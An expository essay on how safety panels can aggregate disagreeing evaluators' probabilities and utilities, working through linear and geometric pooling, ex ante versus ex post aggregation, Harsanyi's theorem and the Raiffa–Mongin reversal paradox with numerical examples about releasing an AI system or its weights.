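# Pooled Scores and Individual Verdicts: Aggregating the Beliefs and Utilities of Disagreeing Safety Evaluators

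## What evaluators disagree about, and where a panel can aggregate

A safety panel is a group of evaluators who examine a system and advise on what to do with it. The members often disagree, but the company or government that convened them usually wants a single answer. Aggregation combines their judgements into one. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have studied it for decades, mostly for other groups such as citizens, juries, company boards and panels of climate experts.

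Rosa and Karim are a two-person panel that must recommend either releasing a new AI system or holding it back. Rosa votes to release it and Karim votes to hold it. They may disagree about the facts, if Karim thinks the system's safeguards are more likely to fail than Rosa does. They may disagree about values, if both see the same chance of failure but Karim considers the resulting harm much worse. They may also disagree about both, and the votes don't show which. More tests may bring their probabilities closer together, but will do little to resolve the disagreement if they already agree on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, attribute much of the divergence of opinion in society to beliefs, since people who all want peace and prosperity hold very different views on how to achieve them.

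### States, options and verdicts

The usual way to separate facts from values comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato 2018) describes this theory as the canonical one for economists. A *state* is a way the world might be that determines how an option turns out. Rosa and Karim need only two states, one where the safeguards work and one where they fail. An *option* is something the panel could recommend, and it leads to a definite outcome in each state. Evaluator i's *belief*, p_i, assigns a probability to each state, and their *utility*, u_i, assigns a numerical value to each outcome.

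The *expected utility* of an option is the utility of its outcome in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and added up:

EU_i(option) = Σ_s p_i(s) × u_i(outcome of the option in state s)

An evaluator's *verdict* is their ranking of the options by expected utility, calculated from their own belief and utility. Suppose Rosa puts the chance of failure at 10 per cent. She assigns a utility of 20 to a release that goes well, −60 to one that goes badly, and 0 to holding in either case. Release then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 12 and holding has 0, so her verdict ranks release above holding.

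| | Rosa | Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the safeguards fail | 10% | 30% |
| Utility of release if they work | 20 | 20 |
| Utility of release if they fail | −60 | −90 |
| Utility of holding | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of release | 12 | −13 |
| Verdict | release | hold |

Karim differs from Rosa in both his beliefs and his utilities. If he adopted her 10 per cent chance of failure and kept his own utilities, release would score 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 90 = 9 and he would recommend it. If he adopted her utilities and kept his 30 per cent, release would score −4 and he would still hold. So his objection rests on the facts, even though he also takes a failure more seriously than she does. A colleague who accepted Rosa's 10 per cent but put a failed release at −220 would also score release at −4, but would be objecting purely on values.

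### Why utilities need a common scale

Numbers such as −60 represent how an evaluator would trade one outcome against another under uncertainty. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the measurement with fruit. If someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, a banana is assigned a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. A strawberry has utility p if she finds a strawberry for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise.

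The same exercise works for the panel. Rosa's best outcome is a release that goes well, and her worst is a release that goes badly. Given her numbers, she finds holding exactly as good as a release with a 75 per cent chance of going well. For Karim, that chance is about 82 per cent. So Rosa will release when the chance of failure is below 25 per cent, and Karim when it is below about 18 per cent.

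The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary, however. If we multiply all of Karim's utilities by ten, or add 500 to each, he still ranks every option the same way. His rankings determine his utilities only up to the choice of unit and zero point, much as the same temperature can be written as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

This is harmless until a panel averages different people's numbers. Shifting the origin of one member's scale still makes no difference, because it adds the same constant to every option, but changing the unit can change how the options rank. An average of Rosa's −60 and Karim's −90 means something only if a point on her scale counts for as much as a point on his, and their rankings can't show whether it does. The panel has to choose the common scale itself, and that choice determines how much each member's concerns weigh.

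### Two ways to pool beliefs

Probabilities share a common scale, from 0 to 1, so they look easier to combine than utilities, but there is still more than one way to combine them. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) list several reasons a group might want a single set of probabilities, such as briefing a policymaker, checking the group's track record and making decisions for the group. They find that no single method suits every occasion.

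A *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average of the evaluators' probabilities. For each state s,

p(s) = w_1 × p_1(s) + … + w_n × p_n(s)

where the weights w_i are non-negative and add up to one. In an example from Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, three climate experts assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a rise in global temperature of more than one degree within twenty years. With equal weights the pool is 0.5. A panel can also give more weight to the members it considers more competent, and at the extreme give all of it to one expert.

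A *geometric pool* multiplies where the linear pool adds. It raises each evaluator's probability to the power of that evaluator's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities of all the states sum to one:

p(s) = c × p_1(s)^w_1 × … × p_n(s)^w_n

The constant c rescales the pooled values so that they add up to 1. For Rosa and Karim with equal weights, failure gets √(0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.173 and success gets √(0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.794. These add up to 0.967, and dividing 0.173 by that total gives a pooled chance of failure of 17.9 per cent. The linear pool gives 20 per cent.

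The geometric pool gives a state zero probability if any member with a positive weight does. If every state gets a zero from some such member, the pooled values are all zero and can't be rescaled to sum to one. Dietrich and List therefore apply the rule only where every member gives every state a positive probability.

The linear and geometric pools can give very similar results. In a worked example from Pennock and Wellman's *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), one agent assigns a state a probability of 25 per cent and another assigns it 48 per cent. The linear pool gives 36.5 per cent and the geometric pool gives 36.7 per cent. The choice between them depends more on how they treat evidence than on the size of such gaps.

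Dietrich and List also distinguish two purposes a pooled belief can serve. It can be a compromise, which members use when they act for the group while privately keeping their own opinions, or a consensus, which they all adopt as their own opinion. A safety panel that averages its members' probabilities in a spreadsheet is presumably producing a compromise.

### Three places to aggregate

An evaluator calculates an expected utility from a belief and a utility. A panel can aggregate at different points in this calculation.

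*Belief pooling* replaces each evaluator's belief with the pooled one but keeps each evaluator's own utility. With the linear pool's 20 per cent, release scores 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 for Rosa and 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 90 = −2 for Karim, so they still disagree. With the geometric pool's 17.9 per cent, release scores just above zero for Karim, so he agrees with Rosa. Belief pooling alone produces a ranking for each member rather than one for the panel, and every ranking is computed from a probability that perhaps nobody on the panel holds.

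*Ex post aggregation* averages the beliefs and the utilities separately, then computes one expected utility from them. This panel's averages are a 20 per cent chance of failure, a utility of 20 for a good release and a utility of −75 for a bad one. Releasing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 75 = 1, so the panel releases. Gilboa and colleagues trace the procedure to the decision analyst Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 considered experts who each supply a probability measure and a utility function. He thought averaging them separately was correct, though he saw that it can overturn a preference all the experts share.

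*Ex ante aggregation* keeps each evaluator's belief together with that evaluator's utility. Everybody computes an expected utility first, and the panel averages the results. Here that gives (12 − 13) / 2 = −0.5, and the panel holds. (The Latin names come from welfare economics, where they mean before and after the uncertainty resolves.)

So with the same two evaluators and equal weights, one method leads to release and the other to hold. The results differ because Karim has both the higher probability of failure and the larger estimate of the harm. Ex ante aggregation multiplies his 30 per cent by his own 90, giving an expected harm of 27, before averaging with the other evaluator's. Ex post aggregation averages the probabilities and the harms separately and then multiplies the two averages, which gives a lower expected harm.

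A result as narrow as −0.5 also depends on the units. One way to get a common scale is to set every member's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, and Mongin and Pivato note that the resulting rule is called relative utilitarianism. On that scale, release has an expected utility of 0.9 for Rosa and 0.7 for Karim, an average of 0.80. Holding has an expected utility of 0.75 for her and about 0.82 for him, an average of roughly 0.78. Ex ante aggregation now favours release, although Rosa's and Karim's beliefs and preferences are unchanged.

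### What the panel publishes

The panel must also decide how much of this to show its readers. A *pooled report* gives only the aggregate score or ranking. For Rosa and Karim, it might contain only the word "release" and an expected utility of 1, so readers could not tell that the two disagreed. A *per-evaluator report* gives each evaluator's verdict, named or anonymous, and the reasons for it. It would show that Rosa supports release and estimates a 10 per cent chance of failure, while Karim opposes it, estimates 30 per cent, and judges the harm to be worse.

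A panel can choose what to report separately from how it aggregates, since it can compute an average for its own use and still publish the individual verdicts. In a per-evaluator report, each verdict must reflect that member's own beliefs and utilities. If a panel pools its beliefs first and then lists how each member ranks the options under the pooled probability, the list is not a per-evaluator report, even if it names every member.

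### Agreement and Harsanyi's theorem

It seems that a panel should at least respect its evaluators' agreement, however it handles their disagreement. The *Pareto principle* requires this, and Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, distinguishes two versions of it. The weak version applies only when every evaluator strictly prefers A to B, and it requires the panel to rank A above B. The strong version has two parts. If all evaluators are indifferent between A and B, the panel must be indifferent too. If they all find A at least as good as B, and at least one ranks A strictly higher, the panel must rank A higher.

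The principle concerns rankings, which Mongin distinguishes from votes. For tactical reasons, everyone may vote for a candidate whom some of them privately rank last. A unanimous vote on a safety panel is likewise good evidence of a unanimous ranking, but doesn't guarantee one.

The best-known result about the Pareto principle under uncertainty is due to the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked with gambles whose probabilities everybody accepts, as with a roulette wheel and unlike a horse race. Suppose that each individual ranks such gambles by expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group obeys the strong Pareto principle. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights:

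W = a_1 × U_1 + … + a_n × U_n + b

The constant b only shifts the origin. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to show how a sum follows from premises that do not mention adding. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least, so we can set the value of the outcome in which both get coconuts to zero. A fair coin decides who gets what, under one of two arrangements. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

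Under both arrangements, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Each is indifferent between the arrangements, so by the Pareto principle the group must be indifferent too. Half the value of both getting their fruit therefore equals half the value of only Ann getting her apple plus half the value of only Bob getting his strawberry. Doubling both sides shows that the value of both getting their fruit is the sum of the two separate values.

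The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. They change whenever someone changes the units of a utility function, so the scale problem remains. Harsanyi's claim that the sum vindicates utilitarianism has also long been disputed. Amartya Sen and others objected that utilities which only represent choices among gambles need not measure anyone's welfare, and Mongin and Pivato leave the dispute unresolved. A panel that only wants to combine its members' verdicts does not need to settle it.

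The theorem helps such a panel as long as its members share a belief. If Rosa and Karim had both put the chance of failure at 20 per cent, their expected utilities for release would have been 4 and −2. The average of these is 1, which equals the ex post figure, so ex ante and ex post aggregation would have given the same result.

Differing beliefs make the problem harder. If Bob thinks the coin favours heads, he no longer finds the two arrangements equally good, so the argument from shared indifference to a sum fails. The panel would then need a single belief and a single utility whose product in each state equals a sum of the evaluators' utilities, each multiplied by that evaluator's own probability for the state.

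## How pooling beliefs reverses a ranking every evaluator accepts

Even when evaluators all prefer the same option, a decision maker who averages their probabilities and utilities separately can end up with the opposite preference. The standard example is Raiffa's expert panel. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* reworks it into a case with two people, two options and two states, which is small enough to check by hand.

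All the probabilities and utilities below come from Metschl, who calls the people Alice and Bob and the options x and y, and gives no story. The story about releasing an AI model is added here to make the numbers easier to follow.

### Two evaluators who both want a release

Alice and Bob advise a leading AI company on whether to hold back its newest model's weights (x) or release them (y). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and build on it. Alice and Bob don't know how other developers would react. In state s1, release spreads development to many groups that otherwise couldn't take part. In state s2, release entrenches the leader, because rivals stop training their own models and build on the released one. Holding does the opposite, keeping the new groups out in s1 and leaving rivals to train their own models in s2.

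Alice wants few developers because she thinks a small field is easier to oversee, while Bob wants many because he worries about one company having too much power.

| | s1: release spreads development | s2: release entrenches the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Alice's utility of holding (x) | 10 | 3 |
| Alice's utility of release (y) | 1 | 6 |
| Bob's probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
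| Bob's utility of holding (x) | 2 | 9 |
| Bob's utility of release (y) | 9 | 2 |

Bob assigns 9 to a field with many developers and 2 to a field with few, whether or not the company has released the weights. Alice also cares about the release. She assigns a field with few developers 10 if the company has kept the weights and 6 if it has released them. She assigns a field with many developers 3 if the company has kept the weights and 1 if it has released them.

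Using her own belief, Alice gives holding an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 and release 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.0. Using his, Bob gives holding 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 and release 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. Both evaluators rank release above holding, so under the Pareto principle the panel should release.

Alice and Bob both want the release, but for opposite reasons. Alice expects it to shrink the field, and Bob expects it to open the field up. Whichever happens, one of them will wish the company had not released the weights.

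### What the average does to their verdicts

The equal-weight linear pool assigns s1 a probability of (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45 and s2 a probability of 0.55. If Alice and Bob both adopt these probabilities and keep their own utilities, both reverse their rankings.

| | Holding (x) | Release (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, own belief | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob, own belief | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Alice, pooled belief | 6.15 | 3.75 |
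| Bob, pooled belief | 5.85 | 5.15 |
| Ex post aggregation | 6.00 | 4.45 |
| Ex ante aggregation | 4.25 | 5.95 |

Ex post aggregation also favours holding, by 6 to 4.45, while ex ante aggregation favours release, by 5.95 to 4.25.

Let q be the probability of s1. Compared with holding, release would lower Alice's utility by 9 in s1 and raise it by 3 in s2, so she prefers release when q is below 0.25. Release would raise Bob's utility by 7 in s1 and lower it by 7 in s2, so he prefers it when q is above 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, both prefer holding. Alice's actual belief is below that range and Bob's is above it, but the average falls inside, so both switch from release to holding when they use the average.

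Changing the weights on the two beliefs does not restore the agreement to release. If Alice's belief gets weight w, the pooled probability of s1 is 0.7 − 0.5w. For any w between 0.4 and 0.9, this probability lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and both evaluators oppose release. Outside that range, one of them still does. There is no value of q at which both want to release, so no shared belief, pooled or not, can reproduce their agreement.

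Gilboa and colleagues describe a duel with the same structure. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling the duel off at 0 and losing at −5, so each will fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five in six. If each puts his own chance at 85 per cent, each expects to gain 0.1 and they fight. If they shared the same belief about who would win, at least one would refuse. Averaging their beliefs gives each an even chance of winning, and each then expects to lose 2.

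The duel is a bad bet for the two men taken together, since one gains 1 and the other loses 5. On Metschl's numbers, release is also a bad bet for Alice and Bob together, if a point on Alice's scale counts for as much as a point on Bob's. Each accepts it only because each expects to win. Compared with holding, release gives Bob 7 more and Alice 9 less in s1, a combined loss of 2. In s2 it gives Alice 3 more and Bob 7 less, a combined loss of 4. So the average utility is higher for holding in both states, by 6 to 5 in s1 and by 6 to 4 in s2. With equal weights on the utilities, ex post aggregation would recommend holding whatever probability the panel used.

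### The cross table

A *cross table* shows where the two aggregate scores come from by pairing every evaluator's utility with every evaluator's belief. Each entry below is the expected utility of holding minus that of release, so a negative entry means that release has the higher expected utility.

| Holding minus release | Alice's belief | Bob's belief | Average of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | −0.6 | +5.4 | +2.4 |
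| Bob's utility | +4.2 | −2.8 | +0.7 |
| Average of the column | +1.8 | +1.3 | +1.55 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the two actual verdicts, −0.6 and −2.8. The other two cells describe people who are not on the panel. Someone with Alice's utilities and Bob's belief would prefer holding by 5.4, and someone with Bob's utilities and Alice's belief would prefer it by 4.2.

Each row shows one evaluator's utilities under everybody's beliefs. Metschl describes a similar test, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which each person keeps their own utilities and tries out the others' probabilities. Alice and Bob both fail it, because each prefers release under their own beliefs but holding under the other's. The row averages, 2.4 for Alice and 0.7 for Bob, are holding's leads in expected utility under the pooled belief, because the expected utility under an average of two beliefs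 is the average of the expected utilities under each.

The columns do the same for utilities. If the panel averaged only the utilities, holding would score higher by 1.8 under Alice's belief and by 1.3 under Bob's. Averaging the utilities alone is therefore enough to produce the reversal in this example.

Ex post aggregation averages the whole table. Its score is (−0.6 + 5.4 + 4.2 − 2.8) / 4 = 1.55, which matches the 6 − 4.45 found above. Ex ante aggregation averages only the diagonal, giving (−0.6 − 2.8) / 2 = −1.7. It can never produce a reversal, because if every number on the diagonal is negative, so is their average. However, *Bayesian group agents and two modes of aggregation* (2003) points to formal results showing that both approaches have problematic implications.

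Whether pooling reverses a ranking depends on how beliefs and utilities go together across the members, not on how many members there are. A panel of five people like Alice and five like Bob gets the same averages as Alice and Bob alone, 1.55 and −1.7, because each kind of cell still fills a quarter of the table. This is true even though the diagonal shrinks from half of the two-person table to a tenth of the ten-person table, where the other ninety cells combine one member's utilities with another's belief.

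### The gap between the two averages is a covariance

The gap between the ex ante score and the ex post score is a sum of covariances, one for each state. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. It is positive if high values of one tend to go with high values of the other, and negative if they tend to go with low values.

To derive this, let d_i(s) be the amount by which evaluator i prefers holding to release in state s:

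d_i(s) = u_i(holding in s) − u_i(release in s)

For Alice, d is 9 in s1 and −3 in s2. For Bob, it is −7 and 7. The entry of the cross table that combines evaluator i's utility with evaluator j's belief is Σ_s p_j(s) × d_i(s). For a panel of n evaluators, the average of the diagonal is

D = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_s p_i(s) × d_i(s)

and the average of the whole table is

T = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_s p_j(s) × d_i(s)

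In T, every belief meets every utility, so for each state the double sum factors into the average probability times the average utility difference. Writing p̄(s) and d̄(s) for these averages,

T = Σ_s p̄(s) × d̄(s)

Subtracting T from D gives

D − T = Σ_s [ (1/n) Σ_i p_i(s) × d_i(s) − p̄(s) × d̄(s) ]

The expression in square brackets is the covariance, across evaluators, between the probability each assigns to state s and how much each prefers holding in that state.

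For s1, the products are 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for Alice and 0.7 × (−7) = −4.9 for Bob, which average −1.55. The product of the averages is 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, so the covariance is −1.55 − 0.45 = −2. For s2, the products are −2.4 and 2.1, which average −0.15. The product of the averages is 0.55 × 2 = 1.1, so the covariance is −1.25. The covariances sum to −3.25, which is the total of the average products (−1.7) minus the total of the products of the averages (1.55).

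Both covariances are negative because each evaluator prefers release in the state they consider more likely, which is s1 for Bob and s2 for Alice. Averaging beliefs and utilities separately loses this connection. The averages show that the panel gives s1 a probability of 0.45 and slightly prefers holding in that state, but not that Bob, who considers s1 more likely, prefers release there.

A quicker method gives the same figures when there are only two evaluators. The covariance for a state is the gap between their probabilities times the gap between their utility differences, divided by four. For s1 that is (0.2 − 0.7) × (9 + 7) / 4 = −2.

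The covariance can also be positive. If Alice and Bob swapped beliefs, so that Alice gave s1 a probability of 0.7 and Bob gave it 0.2, both would prefer holding, by 5.4 and 4.2. The ex post score would still be 1.55, because the averages would be the same. It would correctly favor holding, but by much less than either evaluator does.

The same identity explains why the two methods gave different results for Rosa and Karim, the earlier panel that disagreed about releasing a system. Ex post aggregation put release ahead by 1, and ex ante aggregation put it behind by 0.5. Rosa and Karim assigned the same utility to a successful release, so the state in which the safeguards work adds nothing to the gap. In the state where the safeguards fail, their probabilities differ by 0.2 and their utilities by 30, in opposite directions. This gives a covariance of −0.2 × 30 / 4 = −1.5, which is the whole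 gap between the two scores. The case doesn't reverse a shared ranking, since Rosa and Karim already disagreed about release.

Suppose every evaluator prefers release, so that D is negative. The ex post score T reverses this ranking and favours holding only if the covariances sum to a negative number larger in size than D. In the example, the size of that sum is 3.25, against an average margin of 1.7. Pooling will not reverse the ranking if all the evaluators strongly prefer the same option and their beliefs and utilities differ only a little.

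The identity also holds with weighted averages and covariances when some members count for more than others, provided each member has the same weight for beliefs and for utilities. A panel might well prefer different weights for the two, for instance if it trusts its engineers more on probabilities but gives everyone an equal say on values. Ex post aggregation then still averages the whole cross table, weighting each cell by the product of its belief weight and its utility weight, but there is no longer one obvious way to weight the diagonal for comparison.

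### Why both kinds of disagreement are needed

If the panel uses a linear pool, disagreement about beliefs alone or utilities alone cannot produce a reversal. To prove this, suppose every evaluator prefers release, so that Σ_s p_i(s) × d_i(s) is negative for each i.

If all the evaluators hold the same belief, pooling leaves it unchanged, so each evaluator's expected utilities and verdict stay the same. The ex post score is an average of these negative expected utilities, so it is negative too.

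If all the utilities are the same, everyone has the same difference d(s) in each state. Under a linear pool with weights w_i,

Σ_s p̄(s) × d(s) = Σ_i w_i × [ Σ_s p_i(s) × d(s) ]

Each expression in square brackets is one evaluator's own verdict, and all of them are negative. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the sum on the right is also negative, and the panel prefers release. The utilities don't have to be on the same scale, because multiplying one evaluator's utilities by ten makes all the terms that involve them ten times as large without changing their signs. The argument does depend on the pool being linear. With three or more states, a geometric pool can reverse a unanimous ranking even when all the evaluators have the same utilities.

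In the cross table, identical beliefs make all the columns the same, and identical utilities make all the rows the same. Either way, the cells off the diagonal only repeat numbers already on it. If Bob had Alice's belief and his own utilities, he would prefer holding by 4.2. If he had her utilities and his own belief, he would prefer holding by 5.4. In both cases he would disagree with Alice, so there would be no unanimous ranking to reverse.

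Chang (1985), in *The Group Consensus Problem*, citing Raiffa and the economist Michael Bacharach, also writes that a group can combine its members' preferences fairly only if they have the same utilities or the same probabilities. By "fairly" Chang means that the result respects the Pareto principle and isn't simply one member's opinion. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, allows the same two cases and gives the example of an insurer who asks a panel of experts which version of a new policy to sell. If the experts all wanted the same thing from the policy and differed only over the risks, the insurer could safely average their probabilities.

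Chang also gives a stronger result in favour of linear pools for members who share a utility function. For any probability the group might act on, some weighted average of the members' probabilities leads to a decision that every member considers at least as good.

This guarantee has a limit, which Chang shows with two members who share a utility function over three actions. One action is a reasonable compromise, in that no other action is better for both members, yet it isn't the best action under any probability. To build such a case, suppose two evaluators agree that release is worth 3 in s1 and 0 in s2, that holding is worth 0 and 3, and that sharing the weights with a few vetted laboratories is worth 1 either way. One puts the probability of s1 at 25 per cent and the other at 75 per cent. Each expects 1 from limited sharing, 2.25 from their own favourite and 0.75 from the other's favourite.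 At any probability of s1, either release or holding has an expected value of at least 1.5, so a panel that acts on a single belief will never choose limited sharing. The two evaluators rank every pair of actions in opposite order, so no unanimous ranking has been reversed, but a panel that wanted to settle on everyone's second choice would need another way to choose it.

Having both disagreements isn't always enough for a reversal, either. Suppose Alice wanted exactly the opposite of Bob, with utilities of 9 and 2 for holding and 2 and 9 for release. She would prefer release whenever the probability of s1 was below 0.5, and Bob would prefer it whenever the probability was above 0.5. On their own beliefs, both would still vote to release. But any shared belief that made one of them prefer holding would leave the other in favour of release, so pooling could never reverse both votes. At 0.45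 only Bob would switch, and the ex post scores of the two options would be equal. Pooling beliefs can reverse both votes only if there are some shared beliefs at which both evaluators would prefer holding. Such beliefs exist in the original example, even though Alice and Bob have conflicting aims.

### Reversals for everyone and reversals in the average

In the original example, both evaluators prefer holding once they adopt the pooled belief, which is a *reversal for every evaluator*. The ex post score can also contradict a unanimous ranking when some evaluators would keep their choice even under the pooled belief. This *reversal in the average only* happens when the evaluators who switch care more, on the panel's scale, than those who don't.

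We can get from one to the other by lowering the utility Alice gives to holding in s1 below 10 and leaving everything else unchanged. Bob still prefers release by 2.8 on his own belief and holding by 0.7 on the pooled belief. The table entries are again holding minus release.

| Alice's utility of holding in s1 | Alice, own belief | Alice, pooled belief | Ex post score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
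| 10 | −0.6 | +2.4 | +1.55 | reversal for every evaluator |
| 6 | −1.4 | +0.6 | +0.65 | reversal for every evaluator |
| 4 | −1.8 | −0.3 | +0.20 | reversal in the average only |
| 3 | −2.0 | −0.75 | −0.025 | no reversal |

The ex post score reverses the unanimous ranking when Alice's utility is above about 3.1. Above about 4.7, every evaluator's own ranking also reverses under the pooled belief. At 4, Alice would vote for release under both her own belief and the pooled one, and Bob would vote for it under his own. The panel still chooses to hold because, under the pooled belief, Bob's utilities favor holding by 0.7, while Alice's favor release by only 0.3.

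Changing the beliefs has a different effect. Suppose Alice and Bob keep their original utilities and start by agreeing that s1 has a probability of 0.45. Their beliefs then move apart by equal steps, Alice's down and Bob's up, so the average stays at 0.45.

| Probability of s1 (Alice, Bob) | Alice's verdict | Bob's verdict | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45 | +2.4 | +0.7 | +1.55 | +1.55 |
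| 0.35, 0.55 | +1.2 | −0.7 | +0.25 | +1.55 |
| 0.25, 0.65 | 0 | −2.1 | −1.05 | +1.55 |
| 0.20, 0.70 | −0.6 | −2.8 | −1.70 | +1.55 |
| 0.05, 0.85 | −2.4 | −4.9 | −3.65 | +1.55 |

At the top, both evaluators prefer to hold, and the pooled score also favors holding. Bob switches to release once his probability passes 0.5, and Alice switches once hers drops below 0.25. Both then prefer release, but the pooled score still favors holding. It stays at 1.55 throughout, so someone who saw only that number could not tell unanimous support for holding from unanimous support for release. The ex ante score changes sign before Alice switches, when her probability is about 0.33 and Bob's is about 0.57.

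Pooling different beliefs can also reverse the average ranking without reversing every evaluator's. If Bob put s1 at 0.9 and Alice stayed at 0.2, the pooled probability would be 0.55. At that probability, Bob's utilities would still favour release by 0.7, but Alice's would favour holding by 3.6, so the ex post score would favour holding by 1.45.

Unlike the other kind of reversal, a reversal for every evaluator doesn't depend on the common scale for utilities. Alice and Bob both prefer holding under the pooled belief, and multiplying either one's utilities by any positive number doesn't change that preference. If Bob's points counted double, holding would still have the higher weighted average, by about 1.27.

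Rescaling one evaluator's utilities can remove a reversal that appears only in the average. In the case where Alice gives holding in s1 a utility of 4, tripling all her utilities turns her 0.3 in favour of release into 0.9. That outweighs Bob's 0.7, so the panel releases, as both members wanted. If a panel's ex post score contradicts a unanimous verdict, the panel should therefore check the row averages of the cross table before blaming the beliefs. If those averages favour different options, the choice of scale may have decided the result.

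Setting the utility scale on principle doesn't remove the original reversal. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. If these four outcomes are the only ones, holding still beats release under the pooled belief, by 2.4 / 9 ≈ 0.27 on Alice's utilities and 0.7 / 7 = 0.1 on Bob's. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) shows that averaging beliefs and summing the rescaled utilities is the only procedure that satisfies a set of axioms. The axioms include a version of the Pareto principle that applies only to options whose outcomes everyone considers equally probable. Alice thinks a release has a 20 per cent chance of spreading development and Bob thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, so the principle doesn't apply to their agreement to release.

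## Why no averaging rule always avoids the conflict

No shared belief could reproduce Alice and Bob's agreement to release, and other panels can face the same problem. Several theorems show that if a panel wants a single belief, a single utility and a ranking that respects unanimity, it can't always get them by using a geometric pool, unequal weights, or a rule designed after seeing everyone's numbers.

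### What the theorems rule out

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied groups that compute their belief from the members' beliefs alone and their utility from the members' utilities alone, then choose the option with the highest expected utility. Ex post aggregation works this way, whichever pool it uses. The theorem also requires that the group adopt any belief all its members share, and that its choice be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is better for every member according to that member's own beliefs and utilities. Only a dictatorship over beliefs, in which the group adopts one member's probabilities and ignores everyone else's, can meet these conditions.

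Even a dictatorship over beliefs doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality. If Alice and Bob both used Alice's probabilities and averaged their utilities, the expected utility of holding would be 1.8 higher than that of releasing, although each of them wants to release.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's first assumption forbids a group from basing its belief on its members' utilities. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showed in 1989 that lifting this restriction does not give two people a compromise. If two expected-utility maximisers differ in both probabilities and utilities, the only expected-utility rankings that put A above B whenever both people do are the ones they started with.

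That result uses the weak Pareto principle. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that even those two rankings fail under the strong principle. A panel that copies Alice's ranking is indifferent whenever she is, but the strong principle requires it to follow Bob's preference when she is indifferent and he isn't.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a version for any number of evaluators within Savage's theory. A *probability dictator* is a member whose probabilities the panel adopts, and a *utility dictator* is one whose utilities it adopts, up to the choice of unit and zero point. The theorem requires a form of diversity among the members called affine independence. Their utilities are affinely independent if no member's utilities equal a sum of constant multiples of the others' plus a constant, and the same test applies to their probabilities.

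Under the weak principle, the panel must have a probability dictator if its members' utilities are independent, and a utility dictator if their probabilities are independent. If both are independent, the same member is both dictators. Under the strong principle, there is no solution unless the members all share a belief or all share a utility.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem concerns a procedure that a group fixes in advance, whoever its members may be. Mongin's theorem concerns a single panel with known beliefs and utilities, so tailoring the rule to that panel doesn't help either.

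### Two options that swap their outcomes

Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity* paper contains a construction that makes the difficulty visible. Take an event E and two outcomes, c and c'. Option a leads to c if E happens and to c' if it doesn't, and option b does the opposite. For any evaluator,

EU_i(a) − EU_i(b) = (2 × p_i(E) − 1) × (u_i(c) − u_i(c'))

The first factor is positive if the evaluator thinks E more likely than not, and the second is positive if the evaluator prefers c. An evaluator who thinks E likely and prefers c will choose a. So will one who thinks E unlikely and prefers c', because the product of two negative factors is also positive. Mongin calls this the paradigm of agreement for opposite reasons.

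A panel with one belief and one utility has to obey the same formula. To rank a above b, as both members do, it must either think E likely and prefer c, or think E unlikely and prefer c', so it has to side with the same member on both questions. If it takes one member's view of E and the other's view of the outcomes, it reverses their ranking. If it considers E exactly as likely as not, or values c and c' equally, it is indifferent between a and b even though both members prefer a.

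This needs an event that one evaluator thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Rosa and Karim both expect the safeguards to work, but they can construct such an event with a fair die. Let E be the event that the safeguards fail, or that they work and the die lands on one or two. Rosa's probability of E is 0.1 + 0.9 / 3 = 0.40, and Karim's is 0.3 + 0.7 / 3 ≈ 0.53.

Now suppose they also disagree about who should test the company's next system. Karim wants outside testers and Rosa wants the in-house team.

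| | E happens | E doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Option a | outside testers | in-house team |
| Option b | in-house team | outside testers |

Karim prefers a because he expects E and wants outside testers. Rosa prefers a because she doesn't expect E and wants the in-house team.

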